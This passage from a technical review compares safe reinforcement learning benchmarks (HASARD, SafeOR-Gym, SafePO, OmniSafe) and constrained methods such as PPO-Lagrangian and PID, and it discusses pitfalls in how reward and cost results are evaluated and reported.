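*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom, each at three levels of difficulty. The agent sees only small first-person images, so it has to judge distances and remember what is out of view. The cost limit is 5 in three of the tasks and 50 in the other three. Each run lasted 500 million steps, with five seeds per setting.

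In Collateral Damage, the agent stands still and fires rockets at moving targets without hitting neutral bystanders. The table gives reward and then cost, which has a limit of 5. The fixed-penalty agent subtracts the cost from its reward.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78.6, 41.1 | 53.6, 61.1 | 34.9, 84.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 68.7, 24.0 | 21.9, 8.2 | 3.9, 1.4 |
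| PPO-Lagrangian | 29.1, 5.6 | 18.9, 5.6 | 12.2, 5.3 |
| PID | 43.3, 5.0 | 27.2, 5.1 | 14.5, 5.0 |
| P3O | 46.5, 6.0 | 27.4, 5.1 | 13.6, 4.1 |
| Sauté | 26.1, 7.1 | 6.4, 3.2 | 2.7, 2.8 |

On HASARD, PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit at every level but always slightly over it. PID control came closer to the limit and achieved 19% to 49% more reward. Tomilin and colleagues call PID arguably the most effective of the six methods, and they attribute PPO-Lagrangian's small violations to fluctuations in the plain Lagrange multiplier.

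The fixed penalty was far too weak at level 1 and too strong at level 3. At level 2 of Armament Burden, where the agent carries weapons back to a base, it did better than both alternatives. It earned a reward of 7.6 at a cost of 6.2, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 4.5 at a cost of 53.5 and PPO earned 4.2 at a cost of 99.6. Overloading slows the agent down, so penalizing it can also help the agent earn reward. At level 3, the fixed penalty earned almost no reward.

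An agent can earn low reward at the hard levels even when the constraint allows much more. Tomilin and colleagues trained a PID agent on the three levels of Remedy Rush in turn, with 100 million steps on each. It earned 18.8 at level 3, compared with 6.7 for an agent that spent all 300 million steps there, and both had costs below 5. In Collateral Damage, training on the levels in turn raised reward by about a third. Much of the missing reward was therefore due to poor exploration, which a better multiplier rule might not fix.

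The published scores also seem to leave room for improvement. Yu and colleagues report that even their own method, with costs within the limits, earned more reward than a human baseline in only six of the 18 settings.

### SafeOR-Gym and off-policy methods

Robot and game benchmarks have no known optimum, so a low score could mean a weak algorithm or a hard task. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with tasks from operations research, such as scheduling chemical production, running power generators and managing inventory. For the deterministic tasks, a conventional solver can find the exact best reward.

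A task counts as solved to "reasonable optimality" if the agent's cost is below 25 and its reward is within 35% of the solver's. This test is lenient towards the agent, which may accumulate some cost, while the solver must satisfy every constraint. Even so, the Lagrangian methods did poorly on the eight case studies in the main comparison.

| Method | Data | Within the limit | Reasonably optimal |
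|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | On-policy | 5 | 3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Off-policy | 2 | 1 |
| SAC with PID | Off-policy | 1 | 0 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | Off-policy | 1 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian was the strongest of the eight algorithms tested. CPO met the limit in four case studies and P3O in three. DDPG, an older off-policy algorithm, learns a deterministic policy, which is a disadvantage when the best policy has to randomise.

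No algorithm solved the blending task or either of the two production-scheduling tasks. In blending, reward and cost fluctuated widely for some algorithms. In scheduling, all of them learned slowly. Ramanujam and colleagues point out that a small change in an action can make a schedule infeasible, and that the resulting cost may not appear until several periods later. A policy gradient works best when small changes have small effects. The signal used to update the multiplier is also noisy under these conditions, so Ramanujam and colleagues expect the multiplier to oscillate.

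The gap between on-policy and off-policy methods fits the earlier finding that off-policy cost critics tend to underestimate cost. But SafeOR-Gym does not test that explanation, and TRPO-Lagrangian differs from the others both in how it uses data and in limiting the size of each policy step.

SAC-Lagrangian's costs also differed sharply between training and evaluation on the power-generator and grid-storage tasks. One possible cause is that evaluation code often takes the policy's most likely action instead of sampling from the policy. In the one-state example, a policy with p = 0.4 would then never take A, and one with p = 0.6 would always take it. On-policy methods can have the same problem, and P3O showed similar gaps on other tasks.

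Off-policy methods can learn from fewer interactions, an advantage that final scores don't measure. According to *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), an earlier set of benchmark code needed tens of millions of interactions because its algorithms, such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, were on-policy. Ray and colleagues argue that model-free methods without a replay buffer have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. If an off-policy agent could learn the same task in 4 million steps instead of 10 million, a run at Safety Gym's limit would include 100,000 unsafe steps instead of 250,000. On-policy methods have the better record on final policies, but off-policy methods may be preferable when training itself is dangerous.

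### Different code and default settings

*OmniSafe* (2023) presents the library of that name as modular infrastructure for safe reinforcement learning research. Ramanujam and colleagues and Spoor and colleagues both used its implementations. Shared code removes one source of disagreement between results, since two versions of the same algorithm can differ by as much as many published differences between algorithms. In Ji and colleagues' comparison of SafePO with older code, OpenAI's version of PPO-Lagrangian earned 66% of PPO's reward at 0.77 times the limit on the Point robot's goal task, while SafePO's version earned 47% at 1.5 times the limit. On the speed-limited Humanoid, SafePO's version did better, earning 72% of PPO's reward compared with 7% for OpenAI's, with both within the limit.

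Comparisons favour a new method tuned on the benchmark when the Lagrangian baseline uses default multiplier settings. For PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO starts the multiplier λ at 0.001 and updates it with a step size of 0.035 on every task, although PPO's reward ranges from about 0.5 on Ant's box-pushing task to 9,118 on the speed-limited Humanoid task. Normalising the advantage estimates can reduce the effect of reward scale, but it can't make one step size right for every task.

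Two studies can also use the same name for very different controllers. SafePO's PID method sets K_P to 0.1 and K_I to 0.01, which are 1,000 and 100 times the gains that Spoor and colleagues used. Their mixed results therefore do not really contradict Ji and colleagues' conclusion that PID control reduces oscillation.

The 2026 comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Belouadah and colleagues do not settle such disagreements, because each team tested its own method.

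### Limits, averages and checkpoints

A cost limit of 25 is harder to meet on some tasks than on others. Unconstrained PPO has a cost of 45 on Ant's goal task, which must fall by 45% to meet the limit, and 829 on Doggo's circle task, which must fall by 97%. In SafeOR-Gym, the same limit applies to penalties for events such as overfilled storage, in episodes as short as six periods. A count of tasks "within the limit" doesn't reflect these differences.

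PPO's reward is also an unreliable baseline. On the Point robot's box-pushing task, SafePO's version of RCPO earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO. PPO had evidently not learned the task, so matching its reward, a score of 1.0, would be a poor result there.

Whether a method meets the cost limit can depend on tiny differences. At level 2 of Collateral Damage, PID and P3O both had an average cost of 5.12 and a reward of about 27. Sauté was the only method within the limit of 5, so the HASARD table marks its reward of 6.4 as the best. Few users would choose Sauté's policy over one that exceeds the limit by 2%, especially since the uncertainty in average cost is larger than that in many tasks. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 40, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7, so average costs of 23 and 27 are practically indistinguishable.

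Combining reward and cost into one score avoids the sharp cutoff but can favour policies that violate the constraint. In SafeOR-Gym, Ramanujam and colleagues rescale both to between 0 and 1, then check which method scores best under each of 101 relative weights. Suppose three methods end at p = 0, p = 0.4 and p = 1 in the one-state example. The policy with p = 1, whose cost is 2.5 times the limit, would score best whenever reward has more than 62.5% of the weight. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling can favour methods with high reward and large violations.

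Averaging cost over seeds can hide runs that exceed the limit. If two of five runs in the one-state example end at p = 1 and three at p = 0, the average cost equals the limit of 0.4, so the method appears to meet it even though no run found a good policy. Ray and colleagues' violation measure avoids this by counting any run within the limit as zero violation before averaging, which gives an average violation of 0.24 for these five runs. Ji and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues report average costs, so runs below the limit can offset runs that exceed it.

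Averages over time have the same weakness. HASARD's scores average the last ten measurements of each run, so a policy whose cost keeps swinging around the limit can score the same as one whose cost has settled there.

Spoor and colleagues suggest deploying the best policy from training instead of the last, so they compare methods by peak performance. This suits Lagrangian methods, since a policy that oscillates around the solution repeatedly passes close to it. But noisy measurements make the choice unreliable. In the one-state example, a policy with p = 0.6 has a 17% chance of appearing to meet the limit over ten episodes, and among 20 such policies there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Retesting the chosen policy on new episodes would expose most of these errors. Without a retest, the best checkpoint's score is likely to be too optimistic, and it should not be compared with another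 paper's score for the last checkpoint.

Training cost is the least standardised of the three results. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks compare only the reward and cost of the final policy. Papers that do measure safety during training count different things. Ray and colleagues include every unit of cost, while Stooke and colleagues add up only the cost above the limit. Belouadah and colleagues, like Spoor and colleagues, count violations but exclude the start of training, which leaves out most of the early overshoot.
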